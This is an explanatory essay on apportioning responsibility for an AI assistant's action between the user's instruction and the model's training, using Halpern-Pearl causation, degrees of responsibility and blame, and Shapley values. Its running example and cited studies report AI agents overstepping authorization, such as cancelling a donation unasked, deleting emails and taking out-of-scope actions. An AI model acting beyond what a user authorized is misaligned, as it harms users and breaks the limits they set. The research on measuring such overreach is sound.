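# Dividing an AI action between the user's preferences and the model's training: degrees of responsibility, Shapley values and the choice of baseline

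## What does it mean to divide an AI action between a user and the model's training?

An AI assistant built on a language model acts when someone asks it to, and how it acts depends on its training. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal parameters, first so that it predicts text and then so that it answers requests in ways the developer prefers. This gives the model trained dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act a certain way in certain conditions, such as asking permission before spending money, or spending it without asking. Many actions need both the request and the disposition. When such an action surprises or annoys the user, people may well ask how much of it came from the user and how much from the training.

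Dividing an AI action between the user's preferences and the model's training means giving each factor a numerical share. The shares, plus any remainder for background circumstances, add up to the whole. Most of the tools for doing this come from lawyers and philosophers, who were working on joint causes long before language models existed.

Suppose a household assistant has access to the family's bank account, and the user tells it to cut spending sharply. It cancels a monthly donation to a charity without asking first. If the user had only asked for a report on spending, the assistant would have written the report and left the donation alone. If the developer had trained the model to check before it cancels anything, the assistant would have asked the user first. The two possible instructions and two possible kinds of training give four combinations.

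| Factors present | Request | Model | Cancels unasked? | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | spending report | checks first | 0 | 0.02 |
| Instruction only | cut spending hard | checks first | 0 | 0.10 |
| Disposition only | spending report | acts without asking | 0 | 0.06 |
| Both | cut spending hard | acts without asking | 1 | 0.80 |

The column of 0s and 1s describes a perfectly regular assistant. Real models are noisier, so the last column shows the same pattern less strictly, using four probabilities made up for illustration.

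The kind of overreach in the donation example does happen. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, then finds that it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond an instruction, built 286 test tasks from them and ran each task with four models under various settings, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. This is probably not the rate in ordinary use, because every task came from a case in which an agent had overstepped. Overreach can involve money too. The test scenario in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes an agent that oversteps by reading the user's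 bank activity to help budget a trip.

### Structural models and but-for causes

The table is a small structural model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Let *I* be 1 if the user asks for a hard cut and 0 if they ask for a report. Let *D* be 1 if the model acts without asking and 0 if it checks first, and let *C* be 1 if the assistant cancels the donation. The regular version of the table is then one equation, *C* = *I* × *D*.

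In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl treat each equation as a separate mechanism in the world. They compare its equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. This lets us use the model to work out what would have happened if a variable had been set from outside. Such an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines the variable with a chosen value and leaves all the other equations alone. If we set *I* to 0 and keep *D* at 1, then *C* is 0 × 1 = 0, so the donation would have survived if the user had asked for a report. If the bank blocks the change instead, that sets *C* to 0 but doesn't change *I*, since the user still asked for a hard cut.

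A factor is a but-for cause of an action if the action would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil suits over harm. We can apply the test here by starting from the row with both factors and changing one entry at a time. Replacing the instruction with the report lowers *C* to 0, and so does replacing the model that doesn't check first with the one that does. A different comparison request or model might give a different result. Each factor is therefore a but-for cause of the same cancellation, which makes the two factors jointly necessary.

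Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, so the noisy version needs probabilities for what they call the context, the background conditions that the equations take for granted. In the example, the context would include the random draw by which a model picks its next word. A 0.80 probability of cancellation means that the equations yield a cancellation in contexts whose probabilities add up to 0.80. Swapping the request lowers this to 0.06, and swapping the model lowers it to 0.10. However, these figures don't determine whether any one cancellation would have happened anyway.

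The modeller chooses what counts as background. In Halpern and Pearl's example, oxygen cannot count as a cause of a forest fire if the model has variables for the match and the dry wood but none for the air, even though the fire needed oxygen. The household model similarly leaves out the assistant's access to the account, without which it could not have cancelled anything. It also leaves out the harness, the software around an AI model that supplies tools and standing instructions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, on the same tasks. To measure the harness's contribution, the modeller has to give it its own variable. With only *I* and *D* in the model, that contribution is either treated as background or included in the numbers for *I* and *D*.

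Setting *D* to 0 takes more work than retyping a message, since someone has to retrain or replace the model. There is some reason to treat a disposition as a stable factor that one could vary in this way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training refines a particular character, the Assistant, whose traits do much to determine how the system behaves, although they are unsure how complete this account is. Their evidence includes an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code in simple programming tasks also expressed desires to harm people, which nobody had trained them to do. But if training shifts a whole character at once, a model retrained to check first may differ from the original in other ways too, which makes it hard to guarantee "all else as it was".

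Comparing runs of existing models does not show what one model would have done with a different disposition. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. Asking plausibly helped, because the simulated user in their tests refused any unauthorized proposal. But nobody assigned the agents to ask in some runs and not in others, so the gap is still only an association, even though it remained after a statistical adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

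### Both necessary, or each enough

Two factors can combine in ways other than joint necessity. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version, the forest burns down only if both matches are lit, so the outcomes for neither match, the first alone, the second alone and both are 0, 0, 0, 1. In another version, either match is enough, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 1, 1. The diagram of what influences what is the same in both versions, with an arrow from each match to the fire, but the equation that determines whether the forest burns down is different.

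Suppose instead that the user had typed an explicit order to cancel the donation, which any model would carry out, and that this model also had a habit of cancelling every donation it found whenever it opened the account. The donation would still be cancelled if only one of them were removed, so by the but-for test neither the order nor the habit was a cause, even though something obviously caused the cancellation.

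*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) discusses a related failure of the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause, but most people still want to call it the cause. The repair is to test for dependence while holding certain actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. The cancellation in the original example doesn't need this repair, because both factors pass the but-for test.

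Passing the test does not tell us how to divide the action. Suppose we credit each factor with whatever would be lost without it. In the regular version, the instruction and the disposition each get credit for the whole cancellation, so the total is 2 for a single action. In the noisy version, the instruction gets 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 and the disposition gets 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, for a total of 1.44, although the probability of cancellation was only 0.80. (Where either factor alone is enough, the same method gives both factors 0.) We need a further rule to make the credits add up to the right total, and *C* = *I* × *D* does not supply one. Even an equal split, which looks obvious in the regular version, is an added assumption, and it is disputed whether any fact about the world could make it correct.

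The record of a single conversation can't even show which kind of case it was, because it contains only the bottom row of the table, and a 1 there fits both 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1. A court looking at a burnt forest has to reconstruct the missing rows by argument, but an experimenter with a language model can often test them directly. For instance, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, deleted a paragraph about consent from the prompts of 76 hand-picked scenarios, and one model's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

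### What the user said and what the user wanted

The variable *I* stands for what the user said. Suppose this user has given to the charity for ten years, was thinking of takeaways and unused subscriptions when typing the message, and is horrified to find the donation cancelled. The instruction is still a but-for cause of the cancellation. So we need to distinguish user preference, which is what the user wants, from user input, which is what the user said or set in the conversation and is only evidence of that preference.

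"Preference" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. These can conflict in the case of the donation. Read literally, an instruction to cut spending hard covers the donation, but the user meant takeaways. Ten years of payments reveal a preference for giving, though a user who understood the household's finances might choose to end the donation. The user may also have no settled preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) includes underspecified preferences among the reasons why behaviour is a poor guide to what people value, and many users would never have thought about the donation.

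Even people with definite preferences have trouble writing them down. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) used an incentivized online experiment to compare AI agents given a person's past choices with agents given a prompt the person wrote. Past choices worked better overall, largely because of this difficulty, and the gap essentially disappeared as participants' prompts came to resemble AI-written ones. The advantage also varied a good deal from person to person, so the average result doesn't justify ignoring what a particular user wrote.

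The user's side of the action can therefore vary in two ways. An experimenter can change the message without changing what the user wants, so that the household and its attachment to the charity stay the same but the message now asks for a report. That is what setting *I* to 0 means. Alternatively, one can suppose that the user had wanted something different, and let the message change accordingly. The want comes before the message and affects the cancellation only through what the model receives, such as the message, the settings, or a record of past payments. If a different want would have left everything the model receives unchanged, the assistant would have done the same thing.

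Changing what a user wants can affect the probability of a cancellation much less than changing the user's words. To illustrate with more invented numbers, suppose that users who would happily drop the donation always send the bare instruction to cut spending hard. Among users who want to keep it, 90% send the same instruction and 10% add that the charity is off limits, which lowers the probability of a cancellation to 0.02. With the model that acts without asking, users who would happily drop the donation lose it with probability 0.80, and users who want to keep it lose it with probability 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.722. Changing what the user wants therefore changes the probability by about 8 percentage points, while changing the instruction from a hard cut to a report changes it by 74.

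A developer can't conclude from the input's large causal share that the user got what they wanted. The share would be the same whether the user hated the result or didn't mind it, because the message would be the same. Some of the user's wants are still causes. The user would never have written the message without wanting to save money, so that want is also a but-for cause of the cancellation, even though the cancellation frustrated another of the user's wants.

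Zhang and colleagues build a similar separation into their tests. For each task, they specify the instruction and what would count as completing it, and they separately specify the actions that the user did not authorize. Of the 6,327 runs in which an agent completed its task, 1,209 also contained one of those unauthorized actions.

### Causing, blame and liability

People who ask how far the user or the training was "responsible" may have blame or money in mind, and both differ from causal contribution. In Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, blame depends on what a person knew or should have known beforehand. They give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but perhaps nobody should blame the doctor if the doctor neither knew nor should have known that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Similarly, a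 user who could not have guessed that a request for savings would affect the charity contributed just as much, causally, as a user who knew the assistant's habits well. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave intentions and alternative courses of action out of their measures, and say that moral questions need both.

Legal liability departs from causal contribution in other ways. Where several factors were each necessary for a harm and sufficient only together, as in the household example, Anglo-American law commonly makes each wrongdoer liable for all of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The law does not need to divide the harm to do this. A person can also be liable without having caused anything, as when an employer is liable for what an employee did, according to an earlier version of that entry. A court might make the developer repay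 the whole donation, or none of it, for such reasons. Its decision would leave open the causal question of how much the instruction and the disposition each contributed to the cancellation.

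## How does formal causation theory grade two causes that were both necessary?

Formal causation theory gives both causes the top grade. In the donation example, the instruction and the disposition each get 1 on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which runs from 0 to 1. The measure builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, which also covers some factors that fail the but-for test.

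### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Whether this instruction caused this cancellation is a question about actual causes. Whether such instructions tend to lead to cancellations is a more general question, which the definition leaves alone. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, a factor has to meet three conditions:

- AC1: The factor was present and the outcome happened.
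- AC2: The outcome depends on the factor in some contingency. A contingency is a setting of some of the other variables, either at their actual values or at different ones.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and sneezes, the throw and the sneeze together are not a cause of the bottle breaking, because the throw satisfies AC2 without the sneeze.

Most of the difficulty is in AC2, which has two parts. Part (a) requires that the outcome not happen when we put the contingency in place and change the factor. Part (b) requires that the outcome happen when we put the contingency in place and leave the factor as it was, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Without part (b), the definition would count too many things as causes, as the rock-throwing case below shows.

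A but-for cause meets AC2 without any changes to the other variables. The wider definition matters when no single factor made a difference. In Chockler and Halpern's main example, Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so no single vote is a but-for cause of the victory. But if five of the other voters had chosen Mr. G, the count would have been 6–5, and voter 1 could have changed the result by switching. Voter 1 is therefore a cause of the victory, and so are the other ten.

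### Counting the changes

A factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must differ from their actual values before the outcome depends on the factor. If the factor isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

At 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 1001–0, it is 1/501. At 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters gets 1, while the five who voted for Mr. G get 0.

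In the donation example, where *C* = *I* × *D*, setting the instruction *I* to 0 also makes *C*, the cancellation, equal to 0 without any other change. So *k* = 0, and the instruction's degree of responsibility is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The disposition *D* also has degree 1, by the same calculation.

The two degrees add up to 2, so they can't be shares of one cancellation. If we add a variable for the assistant's access to the bank account, which was also necessary, it gets a degree of 1 too. The first two degrees stay at 1, so the total rises to 3. In the elections, the winning voters' degrees add up to 6 when the vote is 6–5, and to 11/6 when it is 11–0.

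In the variant where the user's explicit order and the model's habit of cancelling donations were each enough, the outcome depends on the order only if we remove the habit. That is one change, so the order gets 1/2, and by the same reasoning the habit gets 1/2. These degrees add up to 1, like an even split of the action. This happens whenever each of several factors would have been enough alone, but the definition doesn't require it, as the elections show.

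A factor's degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on it. When two factors could each have produced the outcome alone, each scores lower than if both had been necessary, because the other makes it less critical. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

They also propose using the number to check how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose a program must reach a certain condition at least once, and three of its states satisfy it. Each state then has a degree of 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if any two of those states failed. An engineer who wants a good outcome to be robust will want low degrees. Someone who wants to prevent an outcome will want a high degree, because with a degree of 1, a single change is enough. In the original donation example, the disposition has a degree of 1, so retraining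 the model to check first would have saved the donation. In the variant, the habit has a degree of 1/2, so retraining it away would have achieved nothing while the order stood.

### How the degree depends on the model

All of these numbers depend on the structural model, and a modeller can describe the same events with different variables. The case of Suzy and Billy, in which her rock broke the bottle and his would have broken it a moment later, shows how much the choice of variables matters.

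The simplest model has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, which breaks if either Suzy or Billy throws. The outcome depends on Suzy's throw only if we suppose that Billy didn't throw. That is one change, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Billy's degree is also 1/2, even though his rock never touched the bottle, because the model doesn't include whose rock hit it.

A finer model adds two variables, one for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and one for Billy's. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. We can now hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, so whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw. Holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change under Chockler and Halpern's definition, so *k* is 0 and Suzy's degree of responsibility rises to 1.

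Billy's degree of responsibility falls to 0 because of part (b) of AC2. The obvious contingency to test is that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't, which satisfies part (a). But part (b) also requires the bottle to break when we reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0. It doesn't break, because neither rock hits it. No other contingency works either.

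Suzy's degree of 1 relies on an odd scenario in which she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his accurate rock misses with nothing in its way. Halpern and Pearl allow a modeller to bar unreasonable settings like this one. If we bar it, the outcome depends on Suzy's throw only if we suppose that Billy didn't throw. That supposition counts as a change, so her degree goes back to 1/2, while Billy's stays at 0. The modeller has to judge which settings are unreasonable based on what is normal, because the equations don't settle it.

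The same thing can happen with an assistant. Suppose the logs show that the assistant cancelled the donation out of habit as soon as it opened the account, before it acted on the user's order. If the causal model's only variables are the order, the habit and the cancellation, then the order and the habit each get 1/2. If we add variables for which of them actually triggered the cancellation, the habit gets 1 and the order gets 0. A user who disputes the first result could reasonably ask for the second model, since it includes a relevant fact the first leaves out.

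The degree can also change without any extra fact. Chockler and Halpern note that voter 1's degree in the 11–0 election rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if we represent the other ten voters by a single variable, because changing that variable counts as one change however many votes it contains. If a modeller describes the assistant's habit as three separate habits, each sufficient for the cancellation, the degree for the user's order drops from 1/2 to 1/4. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges that there is not necessarily a "right" model, and that the definition does not specify what makes one model better than another.

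The choice of variables has less effect on the degrees of factors that were both necessary. If the donation would have been kept without the instruction, then *k* is 0 for the instruction however we group the other variables. Splitting the instruction itself can still lower its degree. Suppose the user asked for a hard cut in the message and had also chosen one in the settings, and either would have been enough for a model that acts without asking to cut the donation. With a separate variable for each, the message and the setting each get 1/2, while the model's disposition still gets 1. With a single variable for all the user's input, that input gets 1 again.

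### The modified definition

Halpern later changed the definition of causation. He and Pearl had already revised it once, because of cases like this one. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't. That contingency requires two changes, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives A a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

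Models could easily have dormant dispositions that fit this pattern. Suppose the user orders the cancellation while a savings mode is off, and the model has a trained habit of cancelling donations whenever that mode is on. The habit would get a degree of responsibility of 1/3 even though it played no part in the cancellation.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a simpler rule. When we look for a contingency, we may hold other variables at their actual values, but we may not change them. The dormant habit then no longer counts as a cause, because the contingency that made it look like one required turning the savings mode on. The rule also makes part (b) of AC2 unnecessary.

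Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under the original, revised and modified definitions, so two factors that were both necessary are each causes under all three. The modified definition gives a different result for two factors that were each enough. Removing the habit doesn't save the donation while the order is in place, and the modified definition no longer lets us assume the order was absent. The cause is therefore the pair, and each factor is only part of it. Halpern says that separating these two kinds of case is arguably a point in favour of the modified definition, though calling each factor a cause is also arguably a point in favour of the older ones.

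This requires a new formula for the degree of responsibility. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) gives it as 1/*k*, where *k* is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed, again as small as possible. For the order and the habit, the cause has two variables and we hold nothing fixed, so each still gets 1/2. Suzy's degree in the finer model changes to 1/2, because we have to hold fixed that Billy's rock missed to show that her throw was a cause, and that variable now counts.

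The table applies both formulas to each case.

| Case | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and disposition, both necessary | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Order and habit, each enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| One voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Suzy and Billy, finer model | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Dormant habit | 1/3 | 0 |
| Gang leader and obedient follower | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

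The last row comes from an objection to Halpern's 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, which presents the modified definition as the best of the three. Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Joseph Y. Halpern's Actual Causality*, imagine a gang leader who orders the others to join him in a murder. They obey, everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. If the leader hadn't acted, nobody would have, so he is a but-for cause. If a follower hadn't fired, the leader's shot would still have killed the victim, so the follower is neither a cause nor part of one under the modified definition. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable. They add that making obedience merely probable doesn't help, because the probability that the follower's shot was a cause is still zero.

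According to the review, Halpern accepted the same result for the abstract version of the case. This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive moral responsibility from the modified definition. It doesn't affect the donation example, where the disposition was in place before the user typed anything and the instruction could not have cancelled the donation without that disposition.

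In another of Halpern's cases, the modified definition seems too lenient. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Only the first company is a cause under the modified definition, because the fish would have died whatever the second one did. Halpern says that in law one would typically want to call the second company a contributing cause too. He suggests handling this with degree of blame, which takes into account what the company knew about how much pollutant there would be.

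### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a person knew before acting. It is the average of the action's degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible, weighted by the probability the person gave each one.

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his own shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1 but his degree of blame would be 0.

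Degree of blame can distinguish the user from the developer where degree of responsibility can't. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) the user thought there was a 10% chance that the assistant would act without asking. The instruction's degree of responsibility is 0 if the assistant checks first, because nothing is then cancelled without asking, and 1 if it doesn't, so the user's degree of blame is 0.1. If the developer expected 30% of households like this one to ask for a hard cut at some point, its degree of blame for releasing a model that acts without asking is 0.3 for any one household.

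These two numbers don't add up to 1 either, and they depend on what the two parties believed rather than how much each factor contributed. If the user had read a review that warned about the assistant's habits, their degree of blame would be much higher, although the assistant would have done the same thing. After the donation has gone, a user who knows the equation also knows that the assistant doesn't check first, so the expected degree of responsibility based on those later beliefs is 1. Chockler and Halpern, citing Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law, note that different legal theories have used what the person believed before acting, what they should have believed, or what they believed afterwards.

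Other measures of blame also use probabilities. A later one, the "degree of blameworthiness", measures how far an agent minimized the probability of the outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) rejects it and proposes different conditions, so there is no settled way to measure blame.

### Can the degrees apportion anything?

If every necessary factor gets 1, the measure doesn't help divide an action between them. Chockler and Halpern raise a similar complaint. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. Yet voters in the second election often say things like "Don't just blame me; I wasn't the only one who voted for him!" Chockler and Halpern think a more refined notion might be useful here, and mention that Halpern was working on one that uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint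 result.

The measure also ignores how many contingencies would make a factor decisive, as *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out. In the 11–0 election, there are 252 ways to choose the five other voters who would have to switch. Each voter's degree of responsibility would still be 1/6 if only one of those ways worked.

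Giving the variables weights does not separate two causes that were both necessary. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Intuitively, the first person bears more of the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern say that both have a degree of 1/2, but this seems to be a slip. The porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so both are but-for causes with a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern propose dividing a factor's weight by the total weight of that factor and the other variables in the lightest contingency that works. If either load alone would have brought the porch down, this would give 0.9 and 0.1, which matches the intuition. But a but-for cause needs no contingency, so its weight is divided by itself and the result is always 1. The proposal therefore fails in the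 porch case, and in the donation case no choice of weights could move the instruction or the disposition away from 1.

Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure to explain why a voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 one, not to divide responsibility into shares, so the degrees don't need to add up to any particular total. But they also consider using the degrees to divide a bill. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of 1/2, and Chockler and Halpern ask whether each should pay $50. They then ask whether it should make a difference if it took both rocks to break the bottle. Each thrower would then have a degree of 1, so multiplying each degree by the bottle's value would mean charging them $200 in total.

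American tort law can hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm, rather than for a share based on degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern note that if Billy is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. That rule fits well with a degree of 1 for each necessary cause, but poorly with degrees below 1.

Someone who still wants shares could divide each degree by the total. The instruction and the disposition would then get 1/2 each, but only because the modeller listed two necessary factors. If the modeller adds the assistant's access to the account, each share falls to 1/3, even though the assistant, the user and the cancellation are the same.

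## How does the Shapley value divide the same action?

The Shapley value gives each factor the average amount it adds to the result across all the orders in which the factors could be added. In the noisy version of the donation example, the instruction gets 0.41 and the disposition gets 0.37. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these numbers are shares, and they add up to 0.80 together with the 0.02 probability of a cancellation when neither factor is present.

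Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games in which players form groups and earn something together. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) reports that Shapley first asked what a player could reasonably expect from taking part. But he also required the shares to add up to the whole gain and equal players to be treated equally, which makes the value more of a normative tool. Researchers have since applied the rule to things other than players in a game. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys work that uses it to measure responsibility in formal models of software. In the donation example, the players are the instruction and the disposition, and the gain they share is a higher probability of cancellation.

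### A number for every set of factors

The calculation starts from a value function *v*, which assigns a number to every set of factors. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability that the assistant cancels the donation unasked when only the factors in *S* are in place. The table in the first section gives all four values:

*v*(neither) = 0.02, *v*(*I*) = 0.10, *v*(*D*) = 0.06, *v*(*I*, *D*) = 0.80

As in the structural model, these have to be the results of setting the factors, not just observing them. Otherwise, if households that ask for hard cuts also tend to choose assistants that act without asking, some of the disposition's effect would show up as an effect of the instruction. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) defines the value function by setting the factors.

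For *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*i* and the factors before it) − *v*(the factors before it)]

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders. Two factors have only two orders, so the instruction's value is half of what it adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds when it comes last:

φ(*I*) = ½ [*v*(*I*) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(*I*, *D*) − *v*(*D*)]

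If the instruction comes first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10, a rise of 0.08. If it comes after the disposition, it raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.80, a rise of 0.74. The average is (0.08 + 0.74)/2 = 0.41. The disposition adds 0.04 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes last, for an average of 0.37. In either order, the two together raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.80, so the averages must add up to 0.78. Of the full 0.80, about 51% goes to the instruction, 46% to the disposition and 3% to the background.

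In the regular version, where *C* = *I* × *D*, each factor adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes last, so each gets the average, 1/2.

With two factors, the average also has a fairly concrete meaning. Here, 0.41 is the instruction's average effect across an even mix of the two models. Suppose half of a developer's assistants check first and half act without asking, and we change the request from a report to a hard cut in every household. Cancellations rise by 8 percentage points in the first half and by 74 in the second, or 41 overall. But the family in the example had only the model that acts without asking, and with that model the instruction made a difference of 74 points.

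### Which axiom produces the equal halves

People usually defend the Shapley value by its axioms. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between having all the factors and having none, which is 0.78 here.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every set of other factors get the same share.
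- Null player: a factor that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, a factor's share under it is the sum of its shares under those two. (Frye and colleagues use linearity, which also covers multiplying a value function by a constant.)

The symmetry axiom forces the equal halves. In the regular version, efficiency only requires the two shares to add up to 1. A rule that always gave the instruction nine-tenths of any joint effect would satisfy the other three axioms.

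Symmetry doesn't apply directly to the noisy version, because the instruction alone adds 0.08 and the disposition alone adds only 0.04, but additivity lets us apply it to part of the rise. We can write the rise of 0.78 as the sum of three simpler value functions: one worth 0.08 whenever the instruction is present, one worth 0.04 whenever the disposition is present, and one worth 0.66 only when both are. The null player and efficiency axioms give all of the 0.08 to the instruction and all of the 0.04 to the disposition. In the last function the two factors are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them 0.33 each. The totals are again 0.41 for the instruction and 0.37 for the disposition, this time without considering the order in which the factors are added.

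Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, point out that symmetry assumes the players are alike in every respect that the value function leaves out. They imagine two players who earn nothing alone and one unit together. The Shapley value splits the unit equally, even if one player had to work much harder or represents many more people. The instruction and the disposition also differ in ways that the table omits. The user typed the instruction in a few seconds, while the developer needed a training run to produce the disposition, which then affects every household that uses the model. Effort and scale probably shouldn't change a causal share, but anyone who adopts the symmetry axiom has already assumed that they shouldn't.

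### The part that belongs to both

The 0.66 is the interaction term, the part of the joint effect that is left after we subtract each factor's separate effect:

*v*(*I*, *D*) − *v*(*I*) − *v*(*D*) + *v*(neither) = 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.66

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) treats this expression as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative. The expression measures how much one factor's effect changes when the other is present. The instruction adds 0.08 with a model that checks first and 0.74 with one that doesn't, a difference of 0.66. The disposition's two effects, 0.04 and 0.70, differ by the same amount.

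The interaction makes up about 85% of the 0.78, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the instruction and the disposition. The instruction gets 0.41, which is 0.08 for its separate effect plus 0.33 for half the interaction, and the disposition gets 0.04 + 0.33 = 0.37. The instruction's share is slightly larger only because its separate effect is larger.

*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) describes three ways to handle interactions when measuring how much each input contributes to the variation in an output. Some measures count only separate effects and omit interactions. Others count each interaction once for every input involved. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved when the inputs are independent. Applied to the donation, these approaches give totals of 0.12, 1.44 and 0.78.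 The 1.44 is the total from the first section, which was too high because it included the 0.66 twice.

In 1959, John Harsanyi introduced a general version of the interaction term, which he called a dividend. A group's dividend is what the group achieves together, minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Measured as rises above the background, the dividends in the donation example are 0.08 for the instruction alone, 0.04 for the disposition alone and 0.66 for the pair. To find the dividend of three factors together, we would subtract the dividends of the pairs as well as those of the single factors. Dehez reports Harsanyi's result that splitting each group's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley value.

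The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the possible combinations of the other factors, so it equals the dividend when there are only two factors. With more factors, the two can differ. Suppose the regular version has a third necessary factor, the assistant's access to the account. The instruction and the disposition then have an interaction of 1 when the assistant has access and 0 when it doesn't, so their index is 1/2. Their dividend is 0, because the two produce nothing without access. The whole dividend of 1 belongs to the three factors together.

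For a single factor, the index is the Shapley value, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes. Shapley values already contain the interaction, so reporting all the indices together counts it twice. In the noisy example, the indices are 0.41, 0.37 and 0.66, which again add up to 1.44. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed their Shapley-Taylor index to avoid this. It gives 0.08, 0.04 and 0.66, which add up to 0.78. The analyst first chooses the largest group size to report. If that size is one, the result is the Shapley value. If it is two, the index spreads any interaction among three or more factors over the pairs. With account access included, each of the three pairs in the regular version would get 1/3.

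The interaction term can also be negative. In the variant of the example where either the user's order or the model's habit was enough on its own to cancel the donation, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The separate effects add up to 2, and the −1 corrects for their overlap. It doesn't mean that either factor helped to save the donation. The Shapley value divides this correction equally, which leaves each factor with 1/2, the same split as when both factors are necessary. The table adds a case in which each factor raises the probability by 1/2 regardless of the other.

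| Case | Outcome with neither, first only, second only, both | Separate effects | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 and 0 | +1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
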